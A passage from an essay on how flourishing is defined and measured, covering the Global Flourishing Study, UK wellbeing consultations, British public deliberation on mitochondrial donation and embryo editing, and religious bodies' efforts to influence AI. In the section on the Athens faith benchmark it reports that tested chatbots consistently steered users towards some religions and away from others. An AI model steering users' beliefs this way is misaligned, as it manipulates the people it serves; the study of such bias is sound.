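The factors associated with flourishing vary considerably from country to country. Married people scored higher than single people in most places, but lower in India and Tanzania. Employed people scored 1.5 points above unemployed people in the United States but only 0.09 points above them in Kenya, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. Scores rose with age in several countries, including Brazil and Sweden, but mostly fell with age in Poland. People who attended religious services more than once a week scored 2.33 points above those who never attended in Hong Kong, compared with 0.15 points in India. Some patterns were much more uniform.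 For example, adults who reported childhood abuse had lower scores in every country where researchers asked about it. These are all associations, and healthier or happier people may also find it easier to hold a job or attend religious services.

The researchers may learn more about which comes first by following people over time. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports that 62% of participants returned for the second wave, although only 23.5% did in Hong Kong. It also describes the addition of mainland China.

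None of this can show that the six domains are the right ones. A survey covers only what researchers choose to ask about. People who score well on one question usually score well on the others, but that doesn't make each one part of a good life. Owning a car might correlate with the other answers too, and an Amish bishop wouldn't conclude that it belonged on the list. VanderWeele and colleagues note that some researchers consider financial security part of well-being and others consider it only a cause. They don't take a side, and they publish the scores both ways. When they include financial security, Brazil drops from ninth to fifteenth and Sweden rises from eighteenth to thirteenth. Researchers couldn't determine which ranking is correct by collecting more data.

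The researchers acknowledge that there is no unique way to divide up a person's life, and they start from what different cultures have in common. That is a reasonable way to compare countries, but it tends to leave out goods that matter intensely to one tradition. They left spiritual well-being out of the index partly because religions disagree about what it is. The index also omits humility, which is central to Amish life. For one of the character questions, people rate how far they "always act to promote good", and an Amish man might worry that giving himself ten out of ten would be prideful.

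Padgett and colleagues describe new questions about how much participants value the domains. The answers could help set weights that reflect what people care about, but only for the domains already on the list. The choice of domains also matters outside academic surveys because AI researchers are beginning to use them. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites VanderWeele's domains in arguing that AI systems should actively support human flourishing, and some benchmarks already score AI models on how well they support it.

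### Whether consultation only decorates an expert list

If someone has to choose the dimensions of well-being before anyone can measure them, the public might seem the right body to choose them. The Cabinet Office's *Wellbeing measuring what matters* (2014) described the UK framework as built on what people around the country had said, rather than dreamed up by policy makers and statisticians.

Critics thought the experts had kept control. *Is there more to well being than economics* (2011), on the History of Emotions Blog, argued that the ONS was filtering the responses and choosing values for the country. Its writer could not check the filtering because the ONS would not release the original responses. Straight Statistics' *Question marks over the Government's happiness agenda* objected that the questionnaire's fixed options went against the open approach the ONS claimed to take. The timing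 partly supports these critics. In April 2011, the month the debate closed, the ONS added four questions to its largest household survey. They covered life satisfaction, happiness, anxiety and whether people find what they do worthwhile, and the ONS had designed them with expert advice before it could have analysed all the responses.

The statisticians' best defence is that public answers are unusable until somebody works on them. Thousands of people can agree that health matters without having any view on whether to measure it by life expectancy or by asking people how they feel. Heys says that with sixty measures updated at different times, the ONS might have new figures for only thirty, and nobody could tell whether the other thirty would show the same trend. A list that grows to include everything anyone mentioned, without much regard for use, may not inform any decision.

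Both descriptions can fit the same consultation. A good way to tell them apart is to look at what officials did with unexpected answers, because answers that only confirmed the research literature would lead to the same list whether or not anyone listened. Religion was the clearest surprise of the UK debate, but it didn't get a measure, and the preference for local green space didn't reach the headline set. Culture apparently did get a measure, after a second consultation and an organised campaign. So the public had some influence, but more through lobbying than through the original debate.

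Asking the public may make little difference to the broad headings. The ONS, the Bhutanese researchers and VanderWeele's team all included health, social ties and material living conditions, and Nussbaum reached similar headings through her own reasoning and conversations with women in India. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because these experts read one another's work, but a government could probably identify headings such as health without collecting 34,000 contributions.

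Staff made most of the harder choices afterwards. They decided how much of each good is enough, whether one can make up for another, and whether to count a good that only some citizens recognise. Ordinary people could help with these questions if they had time and information. A citizens' jury in Bhutan could hear from a doctor, a monk and a villager with untreated illness, then decide whether someone who lacks health, schooling and income should count as happy if the rest of her life is going well. Statisticians would still have to turn the jury's answer into a number, but they would no longer have to choose the answer.

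## Britain's public deliberation on changing human embryos

Twice since 2012, members of the public in Britain have received briefings, heard expert witnesses and deliberated on whether doctors should alter the DNA that a child inherits. The first exercise concerned mitochondrial donation, which Parliament later legalised. The second was a citizens' jury on editing the genes of embryos. British clinics may not use edited embryos to start a pregnancy.

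### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria supply almost every cell in the body with energy. They have 37 genes, separate from the DNA in the cell's nucleus, and children inherit them only from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause heart failure, stroke, blindness, dementia and early death, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Novel techniques for the prevention of mitochondrial DNA disorders* (2012) explains, and there is no cure. Ministers estimated that one in 6,500 babies is born with such a disease, according to Parallel Parliament's *Mitochondria replacement* (2013).

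To avoid passing on the faults, an embryologist takes the nuclear DNA out of the mother's egg and puts it into a donor's egg in place of the donor's own. The child then has nuclear DNA from both parents and mitochondria from the donor, so newspapers called these children "three-parent babies". A girl born this way will pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children, so the technique changes the germline, the DNA that goes from one generation to the next. The embryologist can make the transfer before fertilisation or shortly after. Making it after fertilisation destroys a fertilised donor egg, and people who think human life begins at fertilisation object to that whatever the result.

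In January 2012 ministers asked the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics, to find out what the public thought. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, began a six-month inquiry the same month. The Council concluded that families could ethically use the techniques if research showed them to be safe and effective enough. It based this on the benefits of living without the disease and some parents' wish for genetically related children.

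### Five ways of asking the public

The HFEA's dialogue cost £220,000 and had five strands. Participedia, a catalogue of public participation projects, describes them in detail. A separate expert panel assessed safety, so participants in the dialogue could concentrate on ethics.

| Strand | Who took part | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops, July 2012 | About 90 people in Newcastle, Cardiff and London, recruited to reflect the population | Two five-hour meetings, one on the science and one on the ethics | Broad support, with conditions |
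| Survey, August 2012 | 979 people in 175 places | Face-to-face interviews | Over half very or fairly positive |
| Open questionnaire, September to December 2012 | 1,836 responses from anyone who wished to reply | Seven questions online, with background information | More opposed than in favour |
| Open meetings, November 2012 | 92 people who chose to attend, in London and Manchester | Speakers with opposing views, then discussion | Mostly positive |
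| Patient focus group, December 2012 | Six people affected by mitochondrial disease, and one more by telephone | Group discussion | Positive, with families free to choose |

Cussins and Shanks (2013), who opposed the techniques, report in *Broad Public Support for "3-Parent Babies" and Crossing the Human Germline?* that 1,235 people answered the questionnaire's main question online. Of these, 502 rejected both techniques, 349 accepted both, and 106 accepted them with caveats. Another 503 people wrote letters or emails, and about 300 of them were also opposed. Opponents made up about 46% of respondents even with the letters and emails included, though Cussins and Shanks call this a majority.

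Campaigns help explain the result. The anti-abortion group SPUC asked its supporters to reply (*Please respond urgently to consultation on mitochondrial disease*), and the Catholic medical federation FIAMC posted suggested points for each of the seven questions. The respondents were not a cross-section of the country, though they may have been entirely sincere.

They also gave different reasons from the people in the workshops. Many objected to interfering with the natural or spiritual side of reproduction, or to any manipulation of embryos. Most workshop members thought that a healthy child outweighed the possible consequences of changing the germline. Their conditions were regulation, counselling, good information, free access on the National Health Service (NHS) and more evidence of safety.

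The method of recruitment probably mattered more to this difference than deliberation did. The survey respondents had not deliberated, and most of them were positive too. However, the people at the open meetings had also chosen to come, and most of them were in favour. Deliberation seems to have contributed the detailed conditions more than the support.

Watermeyer and Rowe (2013), in their independent *Evaluation of the project*, judged the workshops highly successful. Cussins and Shanks were more critical. They said the organisers stopped mentioning one study after it worried earlier participants, and justified this by calling the study only tangentially relevant. The HFEA conceded in its own report that new information could easily disturb some participants' trust in the safety of the techniques. Support that depends on leaving out a study is weak evidence of considered judgement, even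 if the organisers were right about the study's relevance.

### From the dialogue to the first births

The HFEA told the government in March 2013 that there was general support for the techniques if they were safe enough and properly regulated. Ministers largely accepted its advice, while acknowledging that many respondents had serious ethical reservations. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords by 280 to 48.

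Humphris-Bach (2015), writing in *Public dialogue* for a programme that helped to fund the exercise, says the exercise contributed directly to the change in the law. Some participants in Cardiff had doubted that their views would count. The outcome doesn't show who was right, because the public broadly agreed with the scientists and the Nuffield Council, and nobody knows what ministers would have done if the public had disagreed.

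Doctors in Newcastle published the first birth results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in July 2025. Of 22 women who had the treatment, seven had given birth to eight babies, including identical twins, and one more was pregnant. Six of the babies had 95 to 100% less of the faulty mitochondrial DNA than their mothers, and the other two had 77 to 88% less. All eight were developing normally, though the oldest was only about two. The results are encouraging about safety, which most participants had made a condition of their support, but the children are still too young to describe what having a mitochondrial donor is like.

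### A jury of people affected by genetic disease

Mitochondrial donation swaps one set of genes for another. Genome editing changes chosen parts of the DNA, and changes made in an embryo can also pass to later generations. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited embryos to resist HIV and that twins had been born. He later went to prison.

Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022) describes a jury that met for four days that September at a genomics research campus near Cambridge. The organisers wanted it to resemble the patients of NHS genetics clinics, not the whole population. They recruited through patient groups and drew 24 people from 95 eligible applicants by a lottery with quotas. The quotas set the share of women at about three quarters, as at the clinics, and people who had considered testing embryos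 for a genetic condition were over-represented. Three people, all Black British with sickle cell disease or beta thalassaemia, fell ill and withdrew. Of the remaining 21, seven had a genetic condition, nine were parents of someone with one, and five were other close relatives.

The jurors heard about the science, the law, private clinics, and Christian and Muslim views. The ethicist Mark Sheehan argued that there was a duty to act to relieve suffering. The bioethicist Jackie Leach Scully argued that society should do more to accommodate disability instead, and Esther Fox, speaking from a patient's perspective, saw editing as a threat to disabled people's identity. Sheehan took questions in person, but Scully and Fox appeared on video, so the jury's expert leads answered for them. This put the critics at some disadvantage. However, Wellcome Connecting Science's *Evaluation Report UK Citizens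 Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023) praises the experts in the room for talking with jurors without imposing their views.

The organisers told the jurors to assume that editing would one day work perfectly. They then asked whether there were "any circumstances" in which a UK government should consider changing the law to allow it for serious genetic conditions. In a first vote, 16 jurors said yes, two said no, and three didn't know. Some jurors then complained that the word "any" made it hard to say no. The complaint was fair, since a person who thought editing wrong in nearly every case could still have to answer yes.

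For the next two votes the facilitators used a scale from 0 to 10, with a description beside some of the numbers.

| Position | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10: the government should be actively debating a change now | 2 | 7 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 8: it should consider a change, but only with strong guarantees and conditions | 9 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 6: uncertain, leaning towards yes | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
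| 2: perhaps in some future circumstances, but not now | 1 | 2 |
| 0: never | 0 | 0 |

Wellcome Connecting Science gives the final result as 17 to 4 in favour. But two of the four leaned towards yes and the other two thought "not now", so nobody rejected editing for good. Support became firmer between the two votes, while the jurors drafted their conditions. Drafting them may have reassured the jurors, or the mood of the group may have influenced some of them.

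The jury attached 15 conditions. Twenty jurors supported a clear framework for deciding which genetic conditions qualify, and 19 wanted families to be able to refuse editing without any disadvantage. The jurors also asked for free access through the NHS, balanced information about living with each condition, and a law against discrimination based on whether someone had been edited. They ruled out enhancement. The least popular condition, with 15 supporters, was that editing should be available only when there is no alternative.

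An Australian jury on genome editing in 2021 had a different membership, with 23 people from the general public chosen by lottery. The British organisers reused some of its briefing material (Costa, Patch and colleagues, 2022, *UK citizens' jury on genome editing Handbook*). The Australian jury was a better guide to what an informed public would accept, while the British jury could better show how families who might use the technology saw the issue.

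Both were part of a larger plan for a global citizens' assembly on genome editing, which the political theorist John Dryzek and colleagues proposed in 2020. The assembly was to have at least 100 members. Involve, the charity that ran the British jury's sessions, described the jury as its UK component. The global assembly seems never to have met. It would have been a useful test of whether people from very different cultures, after hearing the same evidence, agree about what parents should be allowed to choose for a child.

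### Objections from Habermas, Sandel and disabled people

Some of the deepest objections to changing embryos are about what a good life is, and would apply even if the technology worked perfectly. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that a person whose parents chose her genes may be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life. She can question her upbringing and later reject it, but she can't do the same with a choice built into her body before birth. Habermas thinks this also undermines equality between the generations, because one has designed the other. He makes an exception for preventing conditions so terrible that parents can safely assume the child would consent to the change.

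Participants in both exercises discussed a version of this objection. The 2012 workshops included a film about identity and a talk by a bioethicist. Most people were comfortable with a child having DNA from three people, though some worried about the child's sense of identity. In 2022 a juror pointed out that children could disagree with their parents' decision "either way". This is a good reply to Habermas, because parents who could have prevented a disease and chose not to have also made a choice their child must live with. The jury also wanted parents' reasons recorded so that the child could read them later. This would let the child ask her parents to justify the decision, though she would still have had no say in it.

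The American philosopher Michael Sandel worries more about the parents. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007) he argues that children are gifts, and that parents who try to design them lose the humility and openness that good parenting requires. He also fears that people would feel less solidarity with the unlucky if they came to see bad genes as somebody's mistake. Sandel objects to enhancement but accepts medical treatment, because healing a child allows her natural abilities to develop.

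Sandel's view received less attention. Questionnaire respondents who objected to interfering with nature came closest to it, but they were not part of the deliberative groups. The jurors heard religious witnesses and generally concluded that believers should not impose their beliefs on others. Like Sandel, they opposed enhancement, but their reasons were fear of misuse and of a slippery slope. The published account of their discussions doesn't mention what parents might lose by choosing their children's traits. The jurors did share his concern about solidarity, and asked whether support for people with rare conditions would shrink as the conditions became rarer.

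Disability advocates object that selecting or editing out a condition implies that people who have it would be better off not existing, or at least that their lives are worth less. One answer is that a person can want to prevent a condition without thinking less of anyone who has it, as when a pregnant woman takes folic acid to prevent spina bifida. Advocates can reply that society already treats disabled people badly and that editing would probably make that worse.

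The jurors took this objection more seriously than either of the philosophers' objections. Some gave it as their reason for voting near the bottom of the scale. On the last day they discussed how to define a "serious" condition, and jurors who had such a condition heard others describe their lives in these terms. "Does that seriousness reduce the value of my life?" asked one juror, who didn't think it did. The majority still supported editing, but they included the risk that "society attempts to eliminate disability" in their requirement about which diseases should qualify. Jurors who wanted to wait thought society had to change first.

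### What the questions left out

In both exercises, the organisers took most of the safety question away from the public, by giving it to an expert panel in 2012 and by assuming perfect accuracy in 2022. That left mainly the question of what the law should permit. Many participants answered it by appealing to choice, which let them agree on permission without agreeing about whether the technology makes anyone's life better. Some jurors accepted that people may value their lives with a genetic condition, but concluded that others should be free to decide for themselves.

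Two questions about flourishing came up anyway. The first was how much it matters to have a genetically related child. A woman with faulty mitochondria could adopt, or use a donor's egg to have a child without her disease. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Mitochondria briefing* argued on these grounds that the techniques' only benefit was social. Yet supporters in the dialogue liked the techniques mainly because they would let parents have healthy children who were genetically their own. A desire theorist might accept the parents' wish, while an objective list theorist would ask whether genetic parenthood is a good in itself. Participants do not seem to have been asked that directly in any of the five strands.

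The jurors also had to consider what counts as "serious", because the word was in the question they had to answer. They considered replacing it with "suffering", but found that subjective too. One asked where editing would stop, since the next worst conditions would look extreme once the worst were gone. The jurors ultimately asked for a flexible framework that would be revised regularly. That was a sensible way to make policy under disagreement, but it left regulators to decide which lives go badly enough to justify changing an embryo.

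### What first-hand experience can tell a jury

The organisers told jurors that their experience was a form of expertise. There is good reason to think so, because psychologists have repeatedly found that healthy people expect chronic illness to make life worse than patients say it does. Someone who has lived with a condition for decades can explain which of its burdens come from the body and which from inaccessible buildings or other people's attitudes. Hearing this could help a panel correct its healthy members' mistaken assumptions.

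Patients can be wrong as well. Nussbaum worries that people adapt to deprivation, and the same could be true of illness, so a contented patient might underestimate what she has lost. But it would be unreasonable to assume that all contented disabled people are mistaken, and doing so would make their testimony useless whatever they said.

One juror's account shows how difficult this is. The juror was angry when diagnosed at sixteen and would have wanted the condition gone. Nearing fifty, with a happy life that the condition had helped to shape, the juror would not remove it, but said the answer might be different a week before the next operation. It isn't obvious which of these judgements should count most. The teenager didn't yet know what life with the condition would be like, but the adult's values had developed partly because of it, so they aren't a neutral standard either.

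The jurors also drew different lessons from their experience. Wellcome Connecting Science reports a clear divide between people living with a condition and parents whose child had died of one. One juror, in severe physical and emotional pain, asked how much more suffering anyone needed to see before the law changed. People with the worst conditions often die young or can't speak for themselves, so parents' accounts are essential, but parents did not have the illness themselves and their memories of it are shaped by grief. Some jurors noticed that people disabled from birth were under-represented.

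First-hand experience therefore gave the jury better evidence about particular lives, but not a way to weigh one life against another. It also covered only part of the subject. Whether embryo editing would make society less accepting of disabled people depends largely on the attitudes of people with no genetic condition in the family, whom the organisers had deliberately left out.

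## Religious bodies and the aims of AI

The British jurors had four days to form a view on embryo editing, whereas a religious body can usually draw on centuries of thought about what human life is for. Several religious bodies are now trying to influence AI through teaching documents, meetings with AI companies and tests of how chatbots handle faith.

### What a tradition has that a panel lacks

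A religious tradition already has a worked-out account of the good, usually including how different goods rank against each other. Members of a mini-public, by contrast, bring their own conceptions and have a few days to compare them. Statisticians in Britain and Bhutan had to decide for themselves whether prosperity could make up for isolation, but a theologian can explain what her tradition teaches about wealth and neighbourliness and how earlier scholars argued about it.

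Believers also test their religion's account of flourishing by living according to it. Orthodox Jews, for example, do not use phones or computers on the Sabbath, from Friday evening to Saturday night. A family that has done this for years knows how a day without screens affects conversation at the table, while a jury would have to guess or rely on a short trial. As with the Amish, though, the family judges the result partly by the standards of its own faith, and people who find the practice unbearable may leave the community.

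Finally, religious bodies have some authority over how their members live, though its strength varies. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints tells members in its handbook that AI can help with learning but can't replace divine inspiration or the work needed to receive it, according to *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*, an Associated Press report carried by The Indian Express. The Southern Baptist Convention passed a resolution in 2023 urging its members to shape AI before it affects their churches, but congregations govern themselves and may ignore the resolution. Other groups rely on teaching. *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* (2026), from AI and Faith and IST, offers study materials for Christian and Muslim communities, including a five-unit handbook for Muslims.

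Authority helps a religious body put its view into practice, but it makes members' agreement weaker evidence that the view is right. If a million people accept a teaching because their church teaches it, their agreement adds little to whatever reasons the church had for it.

### The Pope's encyclical and the argument from dignity

Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 25 May 2026. An encyclical is a formal letter in which a pope teaches on faith or morals. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives the encyclical's subject as safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. Leo signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the treatment of industrial workers. Leo XIII argued that a wage can be unjust even when the worker agreed to it, because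 a person's need to live comes before any bargain. The date places AI alongside the factory as something that can change how people treat one another.

*Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, bases its argument about AI on human dignity. Only some steps of that argument depend on Catholic belief.

| Step in the argument | Does it need Catholic belief? |
|---|---|
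| God created human beings in his image, as a unity of body and soul | Yes, or a closely related faith |
| Every person therefore has equal dignity, whatever he or she can do or achieve | The reason does, but many people hold the conclusion without it |
| Human intelligence involves a body, relationships and a search for truth, whereas AI only performs tasks | Partly; some secular philosophers agree on other grounds |
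| Only human beings are moral agents, so people must answer for what AI systems do | Not for the practical conclusion |
| Nobody should pass an AI system off as a person, and AI should support human relationships instead of replacing them | No |

The second step matters most. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) asserts equal dignity without mentioning God. Immanuel Kant based dignity on the capacity for rational choice, which makes it hard to explain why a newborn or a man with advanced dementia has the same dignity as anyone else. *Antiqua et Nova* avoids this difficulty because it holds that dignity does not depend on abilities. But a non-believer can't use that solution, and may have to treat equal dignity as a commitment without a further foundation.

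Believers and non-believers who agree about the third step for today's chatbots could also come to disagree about it as AI improves. Someone who thinks a chatbot can't be a friend because it doesn't understand or care about anyone would have to reconsider if a later system did, but someone who thinks friendship requires a soul would not.

The note fairly clearly implies that the company must not let the eighty-year-old woman believe that the companion is a person. It also implies that the companion could do some good if it helped her to see other people, but would be a poor substitute for them even if she enjoyed it more. A perfectionist could accept all this without being religious. A hedonist would want to know why her enjoyment counts for so little, and the Catholic answer is that people find fulfilment in communion with God and with each other. That premise, which explains what flourishing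 is, can't be separated from the faith.

### The Faith–AI Covenant

The Faith–AI Covenant is an attempt to find principles that many religions and AI companies can all accept. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities runs it with Precognition, a London consultancy. The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice* describes the Alliance as a Geneva-based body founded in 2018 to engage religious leaders on problems such as extremism, trafficking and child protection. Baroness Joanna Shields, who heads Precognition, worked at Google and Facebook before becoming a British minister for internet safety.

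| Meeting | Who took part | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 30 April 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic; Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Sikh, Buddhist and Baha'i bodies; technology charities | Duties of AI builders and institutions; principles for AI |
| Paris, 26 June 2026 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services; the Holy See, the Ecumenical Patriarchate, the Chief Rabbinate of France and others | People seeking guidance from AI; deepfakes; radicalisation |
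| Nairobi, 13 October 2026 | African churches, Muslim and interfaith networks, technology specialists, academics | Young people's development; extremist recruitment; African languages |

The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities (2026) held the New York meeting behind closed doors. Closed meetings let people speak frankly, but they prevent outsiders from learning who objected to what. In Paris, Anthropic led a session on advanced AI systems before the participants split into working groups, according to the Alliance's *Faith-AI Covenant Paris Roundtable Explores Human Dignity, Trust and Resilience* (2026). Such a briefing could correct misunderstandings among the clergy, but a company that explains the technology also partly controls which problems seem urgent, much as the choice of witnesses affects a citizens' jury.

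The Nairobi meeting was more specific. WAM's *Faith-AI Covenant Nairobi Roundtable addresses human dignity, youth resilience, African voices* (2026) reports that participants discussed generative tools that can translate extremist recruitment material into Swahili, Somali and coastal dialects, and the limits of removing such content after it appears. Christian Daily International's *African faith leaders discuss AI safety and ethics at Nairobi roundtable* (2026) lists the All Africa Conference of Churches and the Evangelical Alliance of Kenya among those present. Pastors and imams often know which young people are drifting towards extremist groups, information that an AI company in California doesn't have.

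A fourth meeting was due in Singapore on 4 December, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). The organisers first planned to finish in Abu Dhabi by the end of 2026, but WAM now says the final meeting will be in 2027.

In their accounts of the New York and Paris meetings, the organisers do not mention any change that a company made or promised to make as a result. They describe the future covenant as shared principles and voluntary commitments. Shields told the Associated Press that she hoped for norms companies would abide by. Nobody has published the covenant yet, so it may be too early to expect results. Still, listening at meetings for a year without promising anything would require little of companies and could improve their reputations.

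The host country, the United Arab Emirates, also has interests. *Why faith leaders must be at the table*, an opinion article in Kenya's The Standard that supports the Covenant, says the country wants to convene international discussions about AI and be a hub for building it. The organisers say the country's approach to religious moderation has guided the project. That need not distort the principles, but participants who disagree with the Emirati idea of moderation might find it hard to say so in Abu Dhabi.

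### Whether developers consulted religious bodies

Religious bodies have more influence when a company asks for their advice on a model specification than when it attends their meetings. Anthropic appears to have asked for such advice. The Associated Press reported that the company had written its constitution for the Claude models with the help of many religious and ethics leaders.

"Help" can mean anything from proposing a central idea to correcting a phrase in a late draft. To judge how much the religious leaders contributed, we would need to compare the drafts before and after they commented, and to know which of their suggestions Anthropic rejected. The British embryo jury at least published its votes and its 15 conditions, so anyone can check whether Parliament follows them. A company can learn a lot from a thoughtful priest without consulting the Catholic Church, so it also matters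 whether the religious leaders commented as individuals with relevant expertise or on behalf of their institutions.

Religious institutions have also approached the companies. According to Wikipedia's *Magnifica Humanitas*, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah attended Leo's in-person presentation of the encyclical. America's Catholic bishops have formed a task force on AI and are meeting technology leaders and lawmakers, as Christian (2026) reports in *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns*. The meetings with lawmakers may prove more useful, because a law would bind even companies with no interest in the bishops' advice.

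### The Athens studies of religious bias

Some religious universities have tried to measure how AI systems treat faith. The Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI consists of researchers from Brigham Young University, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva, according to Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026). It released its first three papers at a summit in Athens on 26 May 2026. The papers are part of the AllFaith Benchmark, a set of tests that, according to Deseret News (2026), evaluate how AI models engage with various religions.

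One test covered questions about ordinary life, such as how to cope with grief or whether lying to a friend is acceptable. The researchers compared how often people thought religion was relevant to an answer with how often AI models mentioned it. The first two columns below give the rates reported in Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), and the other two are calculated from them.

| Topic | People thought religion relevant | Models mentioned religion | Gap in percentage points | Mentions as a share of what people expected |
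|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% | 43 | 27% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% | 45 | 18% |
| Ethics | 45% | 5% | 40 | 11% |

On grief, for example, the gap is 59 − 16 = 43 points, and models mentioned religion 16 ÷ 59, or about 27%, as often as people thought it relevant. The difference is large by both measures, though the models did worst on family questions when measured by the gap and on ethics when measured by the ratio. The headline of BYU's own release, that all major AI models "ignore" religion, is stronger than these figures support, since the models sometimes did mention it.

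The size of the gap also depends on an assumption about what makes a good answer. If 59% of people think religion is relevant to a question about grief, it doesn't follow that a model should mention religion in 59% of its answers. A model that followed the majority would mention it every time, even to a grieving atheist. A more considerate approach might be to ask whether the person has a faith before bringing it up. A model that did this could serve religious users well and still score badly if graders counted only first replies.

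A second test checked whether models steer people towards particular beliefs. Axios reports that every model did so consistently, favouring Catholicism, the Baha'i faith and Sikhism and disfavouring Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. AI CERTs, a certification company and so a weaker source, reports that 1,125 adults supplied the expectations in the first test and that the second covered 14 religions and 20 models. It also reports that the models encouraged conversion to Catholicism 61% of the time and to the Jehovah's Witnesses 3% of the time.

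The researchers treat this difference as bias, and much of it may be. But Jehovah's Witnesses, like the Amish, shun expelled members, and a model might reasonably mention this to someone thinking of joining. Deciding whether the warning is prejudice or good advice requires a view about how much harm shunning does. Treating all conversions alike would also imply that it makes no difference to a person's life which religion she joins, which few of the religions in the test teach.

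The consortium's members have an interest in the results. BYU, which leads it, belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. America Magazine (2026) reported that Gerrit Gong, one of the church's apostles, gave a speech in Athens when the papers came out. The church sends out tens of thousands of missionaries, so it has reason to care what chatbots tell people about religion. According to BYU Magazine's *Gerrit W. Gong Announces AI Group to Address Religious Bias* (2026), the consortium wants AI systems to represent religions accurately and without bias. In its favour, it reported bias against atheists, whom none of its members represents, and bias towards Catholicism, although its member Notre Dame is a Catholic university.

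One of the researchers told KSL, in *How does AI feel about faith?*, that religion is an important part of human flourishing and that 75% of the world's people have a religious identity. The number of religious people gives developers good reason to make models that can talk about religion competently, but it doesn't establish that religion is an important part of flourishing. The survey of 22 countries doesn't establish this either, because a link between religious attendance and flourishing scores can't show whether religion is part of a good life or only sometimes a cause of one.

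### Gloo's Flourishing AI Benchmark

Gloo, an American company that sells technology to churches and ministries, has built a more ambitious test, the Flourishing AI Benchmark. Hilliard and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025). It scores how well a model's answers support a person's flourishing across seven dimensions. Six closely match the domains of the Global Flourishing Study, and the seventh is faith and spirituality.

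The designers wrote or collected 1,229 questions, some with a correct answer and some open-ended. Other language models graded the open-ended answers, following instructions for each dimension. They could also score an answer on dimensions other than the question's own, so advice on debt might gain or lose points for its effect on relationships. The best of the first 28 models scored 72 out of 100. The designers concluded that no model did acceptably well on every dimension, and that the models were particularly weak on faith, character and meaning.

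The overall score is a geometric mean: the designers multiply the seven dimension scores together and take the seventh root. Suppose a model scores 80 on six dimensions and 35 on faith. These are invented figures, chosen to show how the rule works. Its overall score is

(80⁶ × 35)^(1/7) ≈ 71.

An ordinary average would give the model about 74. The designers chose the geometric mean so that strengths elsewhere couldn't make up for a bad weakness, but with seven dimensions it puts this model only about three points below the ordinary average. Including faith as a dimension matters more, because the model would score 80 without it.

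Gloo's result depends heavily on its decision to include faith in its measure, which no test could justify. The UK's statisticians and VanderWeele's team left faith out of theirs. Either choice affects which countries or models seem to be doing well. Gloo also has a commercial reason for its choice, because low scores on faith suggest that churches need AI products built for them.

Using a language model to grade answers about faith is also questionable if the Athens researchers are right that every model they tested steers people towards some religions and away from others. Panels of believers and non-believers could grade a sample of the same answers to find out how much this affects the grades. The panels would be slower and more expensive, and would probably disagree with each other, but their disagreements would be worth publishing.

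### Who speaks for believers, and for everyone else

Clergy often disagree with their congregations, which companies may overlook if they treat religious leaders as representatives of billions of followers, as Shields describes them. Most American Catholics, for instance, reject their church's teaching that contraception is wrong, so a company that consulted only bishops could misjudge what Catholic users want.

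The bishops could reply that their role is to explain Church teaching, which doesn't depend on a majority. That is a reasonable defence, and in some ways this role makes them more useful, since a company can learn what users want from a survey. But it means a bishop's advice should get its weight from his arguments and little from the size of his church. The Amish practice of asking every baptised member for counsel avoids part of this problem.

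Agreement between religions may also be too general to guide an AI system. Rabbi Diana Gerson, who attended the New York meeting, told the Associated Press that "religious communities see priorities differently". The Catholic Archdiocese of Newark and the United Church of Christ also attended. The United Church of Christ has endorsed same-sex marriage since 2005, while the Catholic Church teaches that only a man and a woman can marry. Both could sign a statement about human dignity, but it would not settle how a chatbot should answer a man who asks whether marrying his boyfriend would make his life better.

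General agreement can still be useful. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in international discussions of human rights in the 1940s, recalled a participant saying that they agreed about the rights as long as nobody asked them why. The resulting declaration has been useful for decades even though it did not settle those reasons. A covenant could similarly forbid companies to offer chatbots that pose as clergy or exploit a user's grief to prolong a conversation. Such rules would protect believers of every kind and settle what companies do while people still disagree about the rest. The covenant would have to name the forbidden behaviour, because any company can claim to respect dignity.

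Non-believers have a stronger complaint, since they will use the same chatbots. The organisers' lists for New York and Paris include secular technology groups but no humanist or atheist organisation. John Rawls argued that citizens should decide basic political questions using reasons they can all accept, and an appeal to the image of God doesn't meet that standard. One reply is that religious leaders can also offer reasons that do meet it, as *Antiqua et Nova* does when it objects to passing off machines as people. Another is that secular accounts of the good are contested too, so a company that consults only philosophers and psychologists isn't being neutral. Both replies support including religious bodies in a wider discussion, but not holding a separate one without non-believers.

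Smaller religions can be left out too. The article in The Standard warns that AI models represent African traditional religions poorly because the training data mostly covers large organised faiths. Meetings of religious leaders can easily have the same gap, since a religion without a central body has no obvious representative.

### Whether refusing AI is a luxury

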